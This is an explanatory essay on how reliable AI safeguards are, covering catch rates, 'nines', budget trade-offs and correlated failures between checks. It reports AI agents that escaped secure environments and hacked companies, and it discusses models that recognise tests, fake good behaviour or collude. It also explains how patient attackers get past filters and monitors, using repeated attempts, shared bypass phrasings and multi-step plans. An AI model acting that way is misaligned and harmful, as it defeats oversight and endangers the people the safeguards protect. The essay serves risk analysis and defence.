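# Imperfect Safeguards and Diminishing Returns to Reliability in AI Safety

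## What safeguards are and how their reliability is stated

AI developers use safeguards to keep their models from causing harm. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, and have engineers read code before it goes live. None of these measures works every time, so a team that wants to lower the remaining risk has to decide what to work on next. It can add a check that takes little effort to build and catches half of the harmful cases it looks for, or it can put far more effort into raising an existing safeguard's reliability from 99.9% to 99.95%.

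There is a reasonable case for either option. The cheap check adds fifty percentage points of reliability, while the expensive upgrade adds only a twentieth of a point. But a check that misses half of everything hardly feels like protection, and the upgrade would halve the failures of the 99.9% safeguard, which the team depends on. The percentages alone cannot settle the choice because they leave out how much harm each measure is there to prevent.

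Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, compete with one another and across borders. One July issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered new models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence survey that over 100 experts helped to produce, that a company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival.

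### Hazards, safeguards and what gets through

A hazard is a particular way in which harm could come about, and a safeguard is any measure that stops or catches some instances of it. Take a fire that starts in a house at night while the family is asleep. Suppose that the chance of this is one in a thousand each year and that, with no alarm, such a fire kills two people on average. The unguarded loss is the probability times the severity, here 0.002 deaths per house per year. Now the family fits a smoke alarm that wakes them in time in 80% of fires. Its catch rate is 80%, its miss rate is the other 20%, and the residual risk, meaning the expected harm that remains, is 0.0004 deaths a year. In general:

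unguarded loss = probability × severity

residual risk = unguarded loss × miss rate

The second formula assumes that the fires the alarm misses are no deadlier than the ones it catches. If the alarm tends to miss smouldering fires, and those are deadlier, the true residual risk is higher than the formula gives.

The alarm also goes off when somebody burns toast. This is a false alarm, in which the safeguard flags something harmless. False alarms count toward the safety cost, along with the purchase price and the batteries. They can also lead a frustrated family to take the battery out, which disables the safeguard. A catch rate therefore means little without a false-alarm rate, since even an alarm that rang constantly would catch every fire.

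The same quantities are used to describe AI safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a set of filters that scan conversations and block suspicious ones. The hazard is a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to give dangerous help it would normally refuse. On a random sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

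Because dangerous requests are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 0.38% can mean that most blocked conversations are harmless. If one conversation in 100,000 were truly dangerous (an invented figure), the filters would wrongly block about 380 harmless conversations for every dangerous one that occurred. A developer can usually raise the catch rate by making a filter stricter, but this makes the system less useful. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the usual drawbacks of a high catch rate as refusals of harmless questions, slower answers and other running costs. These all count against the developer's safety budget, the total it is willing or able to bear.

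The loss to expect without safeguards is much harder to estimate for a weapon than for a house fire, because fire services have records of burning houses and nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted pandemics. According to the Forum, some developers and outside researchers have begun to estimate residual risk by comparing the safeguarded system with a baseline that has no safeguards. They combine test results with expert guesses about how many attackers there are, how well equipped they are and how long they would keep trying, so the estimate can be no better than those guesses.

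### Counting in nines

Engineers often state high reliability in "nines", roughly the number of nines in the percentage. A safeguard that works 99.9% of the time has three nines. The mathematician Terence Tao proposed a precise version for risks of all kinds in *Nines of safety* (2021), where the number of nines is minus the base-ten logarithm of the probability of failure. Each additional nine therefore cuts the probability of failure by a factor of ten, and the number of nines can be fractional.

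| Catch rate | Misses per 10,000 harmful cases | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 98% | 200 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 100 | 2.0 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 3.0 |
| 99.95% | 5 | 3.3 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 4.0 |

On this scale, a percentage point is worth more the closer the success rate is to 100%. Tao observes that success rates of 98% and 99% look almost alike but are 0.3 nines apart, because the higher one has half the failures. Going from 50% to 51% gains only about 0.01 nines. Halving the failures adds 0.3 nines from any starting point. Seat belts add about this much by roughly halving the death rate in car accidents, and few people think they are pointless because they don't prevent the other half of the deaths.

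But nines measure only proportional changes in risk. Halving a risk adds 0.3 nines whether the risk is large or tiny, though halving the large one may prevent a thousand times as much harm. No number of nines is good or bad in itself. People happily plan a day out around a forecast that is wrong a quarter of the time, but most would refuse to board an aircraft with three nines of safety, which means a 0.1% chance of crashing.

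### Reliable per what?

The aircraft example works because readers understand 0.1% to mean 0.1% per flight. Reliability figures for AI safeguards often lack a unit, and the same safeguard can look excellent or hopeless depending on which unit a developer picks.

The same filter has very different reliability figures depending on whether they are counted per attempt, per attacker or per year. Suppose it stops 99.9% of harmful requests. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 9.5% chance of getting through at least once, so the filter stops only about 90.5% of such attackers. If 1,000 of them try over a year, about 95 succeed, and the chance of a year with no successes is effectively zero.

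By Tao's rule of thumb, repeating a risk *n* times independently removes about log₁₀ *n* nines, so converting a daily figure to a yearly one removes about 2.6. The 100 tries above remove two nines, taking the filter from three to one. The year's 100,000 tries would take it to minus two, which is impossible as a probability, and Tao interprets this as a sign that failure is very likely.

The rule assumes that the tries are independent, and often they are not. Tao imagines a workforce in which most people have learned to do a task perfectly and the rest always get it wrong. A worker picked at random is as likely to succeed a thousand times in a row as to succeed once. Filters can behave in a similar way. If the 0.1% of requests that slip through all share one odd phrasing, an attacker who keeps sending an ordinary request will always fail. But once somebody finds the phrasing and posts it online,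 every attacker who reads the post can get through, and the 99.9% figure no longer measures how well the filter stops attackers.

Published reliability figures use different units. Bengio and colleagues chart the success of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, as the proportion of attacks that succeed within ten attempts. If that proportion is half and the attempts are independent, each attempt succeeds about 7% of the time. A developer could therefore truthfully report the same defence as 93% reliable per attempt or 50% reliable over ten attempts.

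*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the successor to Anthropic's filters, reports the number of serious vulnerabilities found per thousand queries, because some groups of testers sent many more queries than others. This rate depends on which queries are counted. The paper counts only those from users whose queries the filters refused more than 5% of the time, presumably to exclude people who were not really attacking. Including everyone would have lowered the rate without improving the filters.

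The reliability of code review is most naturally measured per harmful change. A review with a 50% catch rate stops half of the harmful changes that reach it. With the same catch rate, a company that merges twice as many changes of the same quality will let through twice as many harmful ones.

### What developers use, and how well it works

The hazards come in three kinds. Ordinary faults are mistakes made without ill intent, such as invented facts or insecure code. Misuse is harm that people do with a model's help, for instance by having it write malware. The third kind is harmful action by the model itself, which has already happened. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked into companies. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents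 attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A catch rate measured in the laboratory probably carries over best to ordinary faults, such as bugs, which don't adapt to the filter. An attacker studies the filter and looks for a way around it. A model can be even harder to measure because, as Bengio and colleagues note, models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

Frontier developers use several kinds of safeguard against these hazards. They filter dangerous material out of a model's training data and later reward the model for refusing harmful requests. Input and output classifiers, some of them language models, automatically flag or block dangerous text on its way in or out. Monitoring is broader, covering everything from the pattern of an account's activity to the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. In code review, a second reader checks a change before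 it reaches the live system. Before release, developers test a model for dangerous abilities and hire "red teams" to try to make it misbehave. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, from theft, and sandboxing confines an agent to an environment where it can do little damage. The usual name for such layered safeguards is defence in depth. The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers test the layers both singly and together because parts that work well alone can have weaknesses in combination.

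Bengio and colleagues conclude from evidence published before December 2025 that technical safeguards "do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts". Users can sometimes get a harmful answer by rewording the request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. One crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The success rate of such attacks has been falling but was still fairly high for models released up to August 2025.

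They call content filters very effective at reducing accidents and misuse, though some attacks get past them. They rate methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge lower, because the knowledge may return. Current techniques lower the rate of ordinary faults, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require. Where a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, users can remove many of the safeguards, so a catch rate measured at release may soon no longer apply.

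Later assessments are no more optimistic. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) wrote in July that some models in circulation beat PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical knowledge and had safeguards that people could consistently get around. They also made society's ability to absorb failures its own research area because prevention was not enough. The same month, Yoshua Bengio said on behalf of a United Nations panel that science could not currently guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). These two assessments and the safety report are not independent, since Bengio chaired the safety report, sat on the Singapore steering committee and co-chairs the UN panel, and both Casper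 and Mindermann worked on the safety report. However, each document drew on a large group of experts from many countries.

The reliability of safeguards is rarely stated as a number that a team could put into the formula for residual risk. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which are policies that link a model's capabilities to the safeguards they require. Bengio and colleagues find that these frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk. A company can therefore follow its own framework fully without stating how many nines of reliability its safeguards have, or what unit, such as a request, the figure applies to.

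## When a 50% check removes more risk than a gain from 99.9% to 99.95%

The cheap check and the expensive upgrade both cut something in half: the check halves the harm that reaches it, and the upgrade halves what the 99.9% safeguard lets through. The value of either one therefore depends on how much harm was getting through beforehand:

harm removed = residual risk before the change × proportion of it removed

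A check that catches 50% of failures and an upgrade from 99.9% to 99.95% reliability each halve the risk they address. The remaining risk can still be very different, depending mostly on whether the check and the upgrade address the same hazard.

### Separate hazards

Suppose an AI company worries that its agents might delete customers' records and that its chatbot might help somebody make a dangerous pathogen. It has no safeguard against the deletions yet, but a filter already stops 99.9% of the pathogen requests. Suppose for now that both hazards would cause the same loss, *L*, without safeguards.

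Deletions have no safeguard, so their residual risk is *L*, and a 50% check removes 0.5*L*. The residual risk from pathogen requests is only 0.001*L*, and the upgrade removes half of that, or 0.0005*L*. The check removes 1,000 times as much. Even making the pathogen filter perfect would remove only 0.001*L*, a five-hundredth of what the check removes.

The upgrade probably also takes more work. If the check takes engineers one week and the upgrade takes 20, the check removes 20,000 times as much harm per week of work.

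Of course, few people think that a deleted database is as bad as a pandemic. When the unguarded losses differ, the upgrade removes more harm per unit of cost if:

0.0005 × pathogen loss ÷ upgrade cost > 0.5 × deletion loss ÷ check cost

Rearranging this gives the break-even point:

pathogen loss ÷ deletion loss > 1,000 × (upgrade cost ÷ check cost)

If the upgrade takes 20 weeks and the check takes one, the upgrade removes more harm per week only when the unguarded loss from pathogens is more than 20,000 times the unguarded loss from deletions. Hazards can easily differ by more than that. In an invented example, a deletion is 100 times as likely as a pathogen release, but the release is 100 million times as severe. The pathogen loss is then a million times the deletion loss, and the upgrade removes 50 times as much harm per week as the check. The company should do the upgrade first, even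 though it improves reliability by only 0.05 percentage points.

That answer depends on the company's guess about the probability of a pathogen release. If the guess is 50 times too high, the two options remove the same amount of risk, and nobody has the records to rule out an error that large.

### The same hazard

Now suppose that the company puts the check behind the pathogen filter, so that it inspects whatever the filter lets through. Out of 10,000 pathogen requests the filter misses ten, and the check catches five of those. Upgrading the filter would also leave five. In miss rates:

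0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005

The two options remove the same amount of harm, so the company should pick the cheaper one, which is probably the check. It doesn't need to estimate how likely or how deadly a pathogen release would be, because the loss without safeguards is the same for both options and cancels out.

The multiplication assumes that the check catches half of the requests the filter misses, not just half of all pathogen requests. If the two safeguards have similar weaknesses, the check will catch fewer of the missed requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a study from which we can calculate the difference between these two catch rates for one pair of safeguards. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, traditionally asked users to approve commands before it ran them. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through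 a research vendor and had one approval prompt in each session replaced with one for a clearly dangerous command.

The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. But of the 116 that the classifier missed, the testers refused only six, or about 5%. Having the testers check the commands that the classifier missed would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

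### Replacing a strong safeguard with a weak one

If the company switches off its 99.9% filter and relies on the 50% check alone, misses rise from 10 to 5,000 per 10,000, a 500-fold increase. The calculations above don't support this swap, because they cover only what a check adds to the safeguards already in place.

A company can also make part of the swap by accident. Suppose the strong safeguard is a team of human reviewers, and they become slightly less careful because they know a new check comes after them. If their miss rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, they cancel the check's entire benefit, because the check catches only half of what they miss and the overall miss rate is still 0.1%.

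It isn't always obvious which safeguard is stronger, though. Anthropic's testers let through 910 dangerous commands, almost eight times as many as the 116 the classifier let through, even though approval by a person sounds more trustworthy. This comparison may somewhat overstate the classifier's advantage, because the testers were not working on their own code and so had less to lose than real users, and because Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default and so had an interest in the result. But real users were approving 97% of permission prompts, and although most of those commands were presumably safe, a rate that high doesn't suggest that users were reading them closely.

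Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering account, describes the classifier as a large improvement for users who had turned off all permission prompts but "arguably a regression" for those who read every command carefully. In tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and the company calls it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". A team considering replacing a safeguard therefore needs to know that safeguard's measured catch rate in actual use.

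### Diminishing returns as successive halvings

The check on an unguarded hazard has a 1,000-to-1 advantage because of diminishing returns. Halving an unguarded risk ten times leaves 1/1,024 of it, or just under 0.1%. A 99.9% safeguard is therefore equivalent to about ten halvings, and the upgrade to 99.95% is roughly the eleventh. Each halving cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion, but the eleventh removes only 1/2,048 of the unguarded loss, about a thousandth as much as the first.

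Radiation shielding is a physical version of this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Half-thickness* defines a half-thickness as an absorber that halves the intensity of a radiation beam. Suppose a hospital has one bare wall and another with ten half-thickness sheets on it, and equally strong beams hit both. A spare sheet would block half of the full beam at the bare wall, but only half of the roughly one-thousandth that still gets through the thick wall. The sheet should therefore go on the bare wall unless about a thousand times as many people sit behind the thick one.

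Each sheet of shielding costs about the same, but in engineering, later halvings of risk often cost more. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on keeping online services running, warns that one increment of reliability "may cost 100x more than the previous increment". In its example, a service has revenue of $1 million and every request is worth the same. Raising the share of requests served from 99.9% to 99.99% brings in an extra $900, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than that. By the same calculation, going from 90% to 99% would bring in $90,000. If each additional nine is worth a tenth as much as the last and costs 100 times more, the return on each dollar falls a thousandfold with every nine.

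Each halving of a safeguard's failure rate necessarily removes less risk than the one before, and it usually, but not always, takes more resources. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Anthropic's newer filters flag 0.05% of ordinary traffic, where the older ones refused 0.38%. The newer filters also need about one-fortieth of the computing power of an intermediate version that ran a single large classifier on every conversation. People trying to break them still found serious vulnerabilities less often than in any other version the company tested. A team should therefore estimate the resources an upgrade needs before dismissing it, because a better design can make even the step from 99.9% to 99.95% easy.

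Google also points out that someone with a 99% reliable phone can't tell a 99.99% reliable service from a 99.999% one, because the phone causes nearly all the failures. Likewise, if a company's hazards would cause similar losses without safeguards, improving the best safeguard barely changes the company's total risk while another hazard has none.

### Dividing a budget

The general rule for a limited safety budget is to spend the next increment wherever it removes the most expected harm, then recalculate, because each time the risk from a hazard is halved, halving it again removes only half as much expected harm.

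Suppose the company has 30 weeks of engineering time and faces three hazards, with losses measured in arbitrary units of harm per year. The unguarded losses are 120 for deletions, 32 for invented facts in the chatbot's answers, and one million for pathogen requests. Only pathogen requests have a safeguard, a 99.9% filter that reduces the loss to 1,000. Each 50% check on deletions or invented facts takes a week to build, and the checks fail independently. The filter upgrade takes 25 weeks, and nobody has found a check that is quick to build and catches what the filter misses.

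| Project | Harm removed | Weeks | Harm removed per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check for deletions | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Second check for deletions | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Upgrade of the pathogen filter | 500 | 25 | 20 |
| First check for invented facts | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Third check for deletions | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Second check for invented facts | 8 | 1 | 8 |

The six projects take exactly 30 weeks and remove 629 of the 1,152 units that were getting through. The company starts with quick checks, but building only those would be a mistake, because they target deletions and invented facts and so can remove at most 152 units. If somebody found a one-week check that caught half of what the pathogen filter missed, it would remove 500 units and rank first in the table.

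The rule can fail when one project would take up most of the available time. With 26 weeks, a company working down the table would build two checks for deletions and have too little time left for the upgrade. It would spend the remaining 24 weeks on minor checks and remove less than 152 units overall. Building one check and then doing the upgrade also takes 26 weeks but removes 560 units. When a project is this large, the company has to compare whole plans instead of working down the table.

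Economists have tried the same approach on a whole country's spending. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected estimates of the cost per year of life saved for 587 measures in the United States. Among controls on toxic substances alone, the estimates ranged from below zero, for measures that saved money, to $99 billion. In a follow-up on 185 of the measures, Tengs and John Graham calculated that moving the same money to the most cost-effective ones would save another 60,200 lives a year.

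The law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, objected that much of this money did not exist. Of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up, the Environmental Protection Agency had never implemented 79. No agency had even proposed the $99 billion one, a control on chloroform from paper mills. Tengs answered that, according to experts the researchers had interviewed, firms might have implemented some measures without regulation. Heinzerling doubted that firms would volunteer for such expensive measures. She also complained that the calculation ignored every benefit except lives saved.

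The budget rule holds even if Heinzerling's objection to the estimate of 60,200 lives is correct. But a company that cancels an upgrade gains nothing unless its engineers move to something better, and the rule provides no money to prevent harms that nobody has counted.

### When one success is enough

The calculations so far assume that harm grows in proportion to the number of misses. That is reasonable for deleted records, where ten deletions are about ten times as bad as one. It is wrong for an attacker who needs a single set of working instructions and can keep asking. What matters then is the chance that every attempt fails, which is the catch rate multiplied by itself once for each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chances are as follows:

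| Attempts | 50% check alone | 99.9% filter | 99.95% filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.9% | 99.95% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 37% | 61% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.005% | 0.7% |

A 50% check on its own removes almost none of the risk from a patient attacker, who has a better than 99% chance of getting through within seven attempts. Upgrading a filter from 99.9% to 99.95% raises the chance that none of 1,000 attempts succeeds from 37% to 61%. The check's 1,000-to-1 advantage over the upgrade on an unguarded hazard therefore disappears against such an attacker. The check is still as good as the upgrade when it works independently behind the 99.9% filter, since either one brings the miss rate down to 0.05%.

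The upgrade from 99.9% to 99.95% helps most at around 1,400 attempts, where it lowers the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once by 25 percentage points. Over ten attempts it lowers that chance by only half a percentage point, and over 10,000 the attacker almost certainly succeeds with or without it.

A developer can often do better by limiting attempts. If it permanently bans attackers the first time it catches them, a 50% check stops half of them. More lenient limits help less. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, goes back to asking a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Under a three-block limit, a 50% check would stop only one attacker in eight before anything got through. Bans also work only if attackers can't open new accounts.

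### When a plan needs several steps

Weak checks do much better against a plan that fails if anyone notices any part of it. An agent stealing data might have to search for passwords, disable the logging and send files outside the company, and auto mode has rules against all of these. If a plan needs five such steps and each faces an independent 50% check, the chance that all five go unnoticed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Even a catch rate of 13.6% at each step, the figure for Anthropic's testers, would stop about half of these plans.

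This works only if a catch at any step ends the whole plan. If a 50% check merely blocks the step and the agent can try again, the agent needs two attempts per step on average, or about ten to get through all five steps. An attacker who has to start over after each catch is much worse off, but still has a 50% chance of succeeding within about 22 tries. A developer that relies on many weak checks therefore needs somebody to investigate the alarms and shut the operation down.

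### What false alarms cost

Investigating alarms takes time, and most alarms about rare hazards are false. Suppose a check inspects one million items in a year, of which ten are harmful. It catches 50% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The check then catches five harmful items and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 2,000 is real.

If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, the check takes about 833 hours a year, or 21 working weeks. A check that took one week to build therefore takes about 22 weeks of work in its first year. Counting this time lowers the break-even ratio from 20,000 to about 900 in the comparison between deletions and pathogens, where the upgrade took 20 weeks.

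*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical small network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intruders. A detector that catches every intrusion can wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 100,000 if two-thirds of its alarms are to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are still real. The false-alarm rate affects this share far more than the catch rate does, because there are so many more harmless records.

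False alarms can also lower the catch rate. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms. Anthropic's testers showed a similar decline as harmless prompts piled up, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

One remedy is to send the alarms to a slower, more careful check before they reach a person. In Anthropic's tests of auto mode, a fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A second stage, which reasons about whatever the first one flags, brought this down to 0.4%. The system blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage also let some dangerous actions through, and the miss rate on the 52 real cases rose from 6.6% to 17%. A false alarm here does little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task.

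If a second stage did equally well on the million items, it would cut false alarms from 10,000 to about 470 and catches from five to about 4.4. Reading the remaining alarms would take 39 hours a year instead of 833.

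## Why safeguards that fail together add little

Suppose a filter catches 99.9% of harmful requests, and a second check catches 50% when used alone. Adding the check halves the remaining risk only if it also catches half of the requests the filter misses. It may do much worse on those requests, as Anthropic's testers did on the dangerous commands that had got past the classifier.

### Independence and shared failure

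Two safeguards, A and B, are independent if learning that A has missed a case doesn't change the chance that B misses it too:

P(B misses, given that A misses) = P(B misses)

Independent safeguards sometimes miss the same case by coincidence. Safeguards with a common weakness also miss the same cases because of that weakness, so they fail together more often than independent ones would.

For any two safeguards, independent or not:

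combined miss rate = A's miss rate × B's miss rate on the cases that A misses

Using B's overall miss rate in the last term gives the right answer only if the safeguards are independent. A filter that catches 99.9% of dangerous requests misses ten out of every 10,000. The table compares three checks that a company could put behind this filter, each of which catches 50% of all dangerous requests.

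| Share of the filter's misses that the check catches | Requests that get past both, per 10,000 | Combined catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 99.91% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.95% |
| 90% | 1 | 99.99% |

The best of these checks removes nine times as much harm as the worst. But a company that tested them on all 10,000 requests could get the same score of 5,000 for each, because the ten that get past the filter are too few to change the score noticeably. To tell the checks apart, the company would have to test each one on requests known to get past the filter.

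### Why hard cases tend to be hard for every check

Suppose that half of all dangerous requests are plainly worded and half are disguised. A check misses 10% of the plain ones and 90% of the disguised ones, or 50% overall. A company installs two such checks, built by separate teams, and on any particular request neither check's result affects the other's. If the checks were independent over the whole mix, 25% of requests would get past both. The actual figure is higher:

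0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41

The second check catches only 18% of the requests the first one misses, because nine in ten of those are disguised and the second check is also bad at catching disguised requests. Ten such checks would together miss about 17% of requests, whereas ten independent checks that each catch 50% would miss 0.1%.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved the general version of this at NASA. They were studying N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and the computer goes with the majority's answer. Let θ(*x*) be the proportion of all the programs that people might write that would fail on input *x*. This measures how difficult the input is. For two programs picked at random:

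P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If the failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is implausible for any real task. So two teams can work in isolation and still write programs that tend to fail together. In the example of the two checks, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, which again gives 0.5² + 0.16 = 0.41.

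The error from assuming independence can be much larger when failures are rare. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented case in which a typical program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but in this case both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many. The second program works on 99.4% of all inputs but on only 36% of those where the first fails.

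Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods. An input that is difficult under method A may be easy under method B, so each method has its own θ, and a covariance takes the place of the variance:

P(both fail) = mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, in which case the two safeguards fail together less often than an independent pair would. If the company's second check missed 90% of the plain requests and 10% of the disguised ones, 9% of requests would get past both checks.

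Some evidence suggests that real checks can complement each other like this. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) used an experiment in which students looked for 16 planted faults in railway signalling programs. On average, the 27 students who read the code missed 43% of the faults and the 36 who ran tests missed 48%, so each student was roughly a 50% check. From the results for each fault, the researchers calculated that two code readers would miss 24.4% of the faults, two testers 30.6%, and one of each 18.9%. Adding a tester to a code reader was therefore better than adding a second code reader, even though testers did worse on their own. One fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code readers.

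If the checks in the mixed pair had failed independently, they would have left 20.6%, so the pair did slightly better than independent checks. With only 16 faults this could be luck, and in one of the two programs the pair did slightly worse than independent checks would have. But it beat both matching pairs in each program. Still, a check can be very different from the existing safeguard and miss too much to be worth adding.

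### The common-cause model

Estimating how difficult each case is takes a lot of data, and engineers often make do with a simpler model. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides, call the beta-factor model perhaps the most widely used approach across industries. It assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures come from causes that defeat every safeguard in the group at once, and that the rest are independent. For two safeguards that each have a miss rate of *q*:

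P(both miss) ≈ β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

If two safeguards are each 99.9% reliable and β is 10%, the first term is 0.01% and the second is less than a hundredth of that, so about 0.01% of cases get past both. If the safeguards were independent, only 0.0001% would, a hundred times fewer. The second safeguard adds one nine of reliability instead of three. A third or tenth safeguard of the same kind would add almost nothing, because the common causes would make them all fail.

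Nearly all the remaining risk comes from β*q*, so lowering β from 10% to 5% helps as much as raising both safeguards from 99.9% to 99.95%. Engineers lower β by removing what Rausand and Lundteigen call coupling factors, which are features the safeguards share, such as the same design, software, staff or procedures. Training two AI filters on the same examples would also create a coupling factor.

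Coupling factors are easy to overlook. The Sequoyah nuclear plant had some water pumps driven by motors and others by turbines, partly so that one fault wouldn't stop them all. A handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) mentions that in 1998 the packing failed in both kinds.

The model's weak point is the value of β. Rausand and Lundteigen report that a checklist in an international safety standard puts β at 1% to 10% for sensors, and that critics find the checklist's scores somewhat arbitrary. There is no reason to expect AI safeguards to fall in the same range. β would have to be 80% to match the 41% joint miss rate of the two checks that both do poorly on disguised requests. The model also assumes that every shared failure disables all the safeguards at once. According to the NRC's handbook, the companies that run nuclear plants have mostly moved to more detailed models,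 but the beta factor remains useful when data are scarce.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail together. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project and accepted each program only if it passed 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on a million randomly generated cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

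The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with the computer's limited precision. More than one checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Similar training doesn't seem to explain this, because the shared faults appeared at both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer shared several with others.

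However, taking a majority vote among three separate programs lowered the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%, a reduction of about 94%. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%. These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming. The most prominent of them, Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, and three of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had followed a casual development process, used classroom programmers, tested too little and chosen too small a problem. They cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

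In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also argued that their programs were at least as reliable as those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, and that the problems in both sets of experiments were tiny by industrial standards.

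Knight and Leveson's best evidence is a later experiment with 20 programs, written by a method close to UCLA's, which also found that failures were not independent. David Eckhardt led the analysis, and his theorem had predicted this result, but the group also included John Kelly, one of the critics. Knight and Leveson's claim was also narrower than the critics implied. They said only that independence had failed for their problem, and that people shouldn't rely on it when calculating the reliability of critical systems.

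Their finding is relevant again. Writing a program several times used to be so expensive that mostly people working on safety-critical systems were interested, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it now that language models write code cheaply. Versions written by a single model presumably share more weaknesses than versions written by 27 students.

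### Do AI safety techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask this about seven techniques for making AI systems behave well. Three of them are cheap to add to the usual way of training a model:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following written principles.
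- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.

The others are less standard. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains things and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into pieces for weaker AI systems, and a stronger system learns from the combined result.

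Dung and Mai consider seven conditions under which each technique might fail. In the table, "yes" means they think the condition could make the technique fail.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't bear the safety cost | no | no | no | ? | no | yes | yes |
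| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | ? | no |
| The model learns early on to fake good behaviour | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | ? |
| AI systems collude | no | yes | yes | yes | no | ? | ? |
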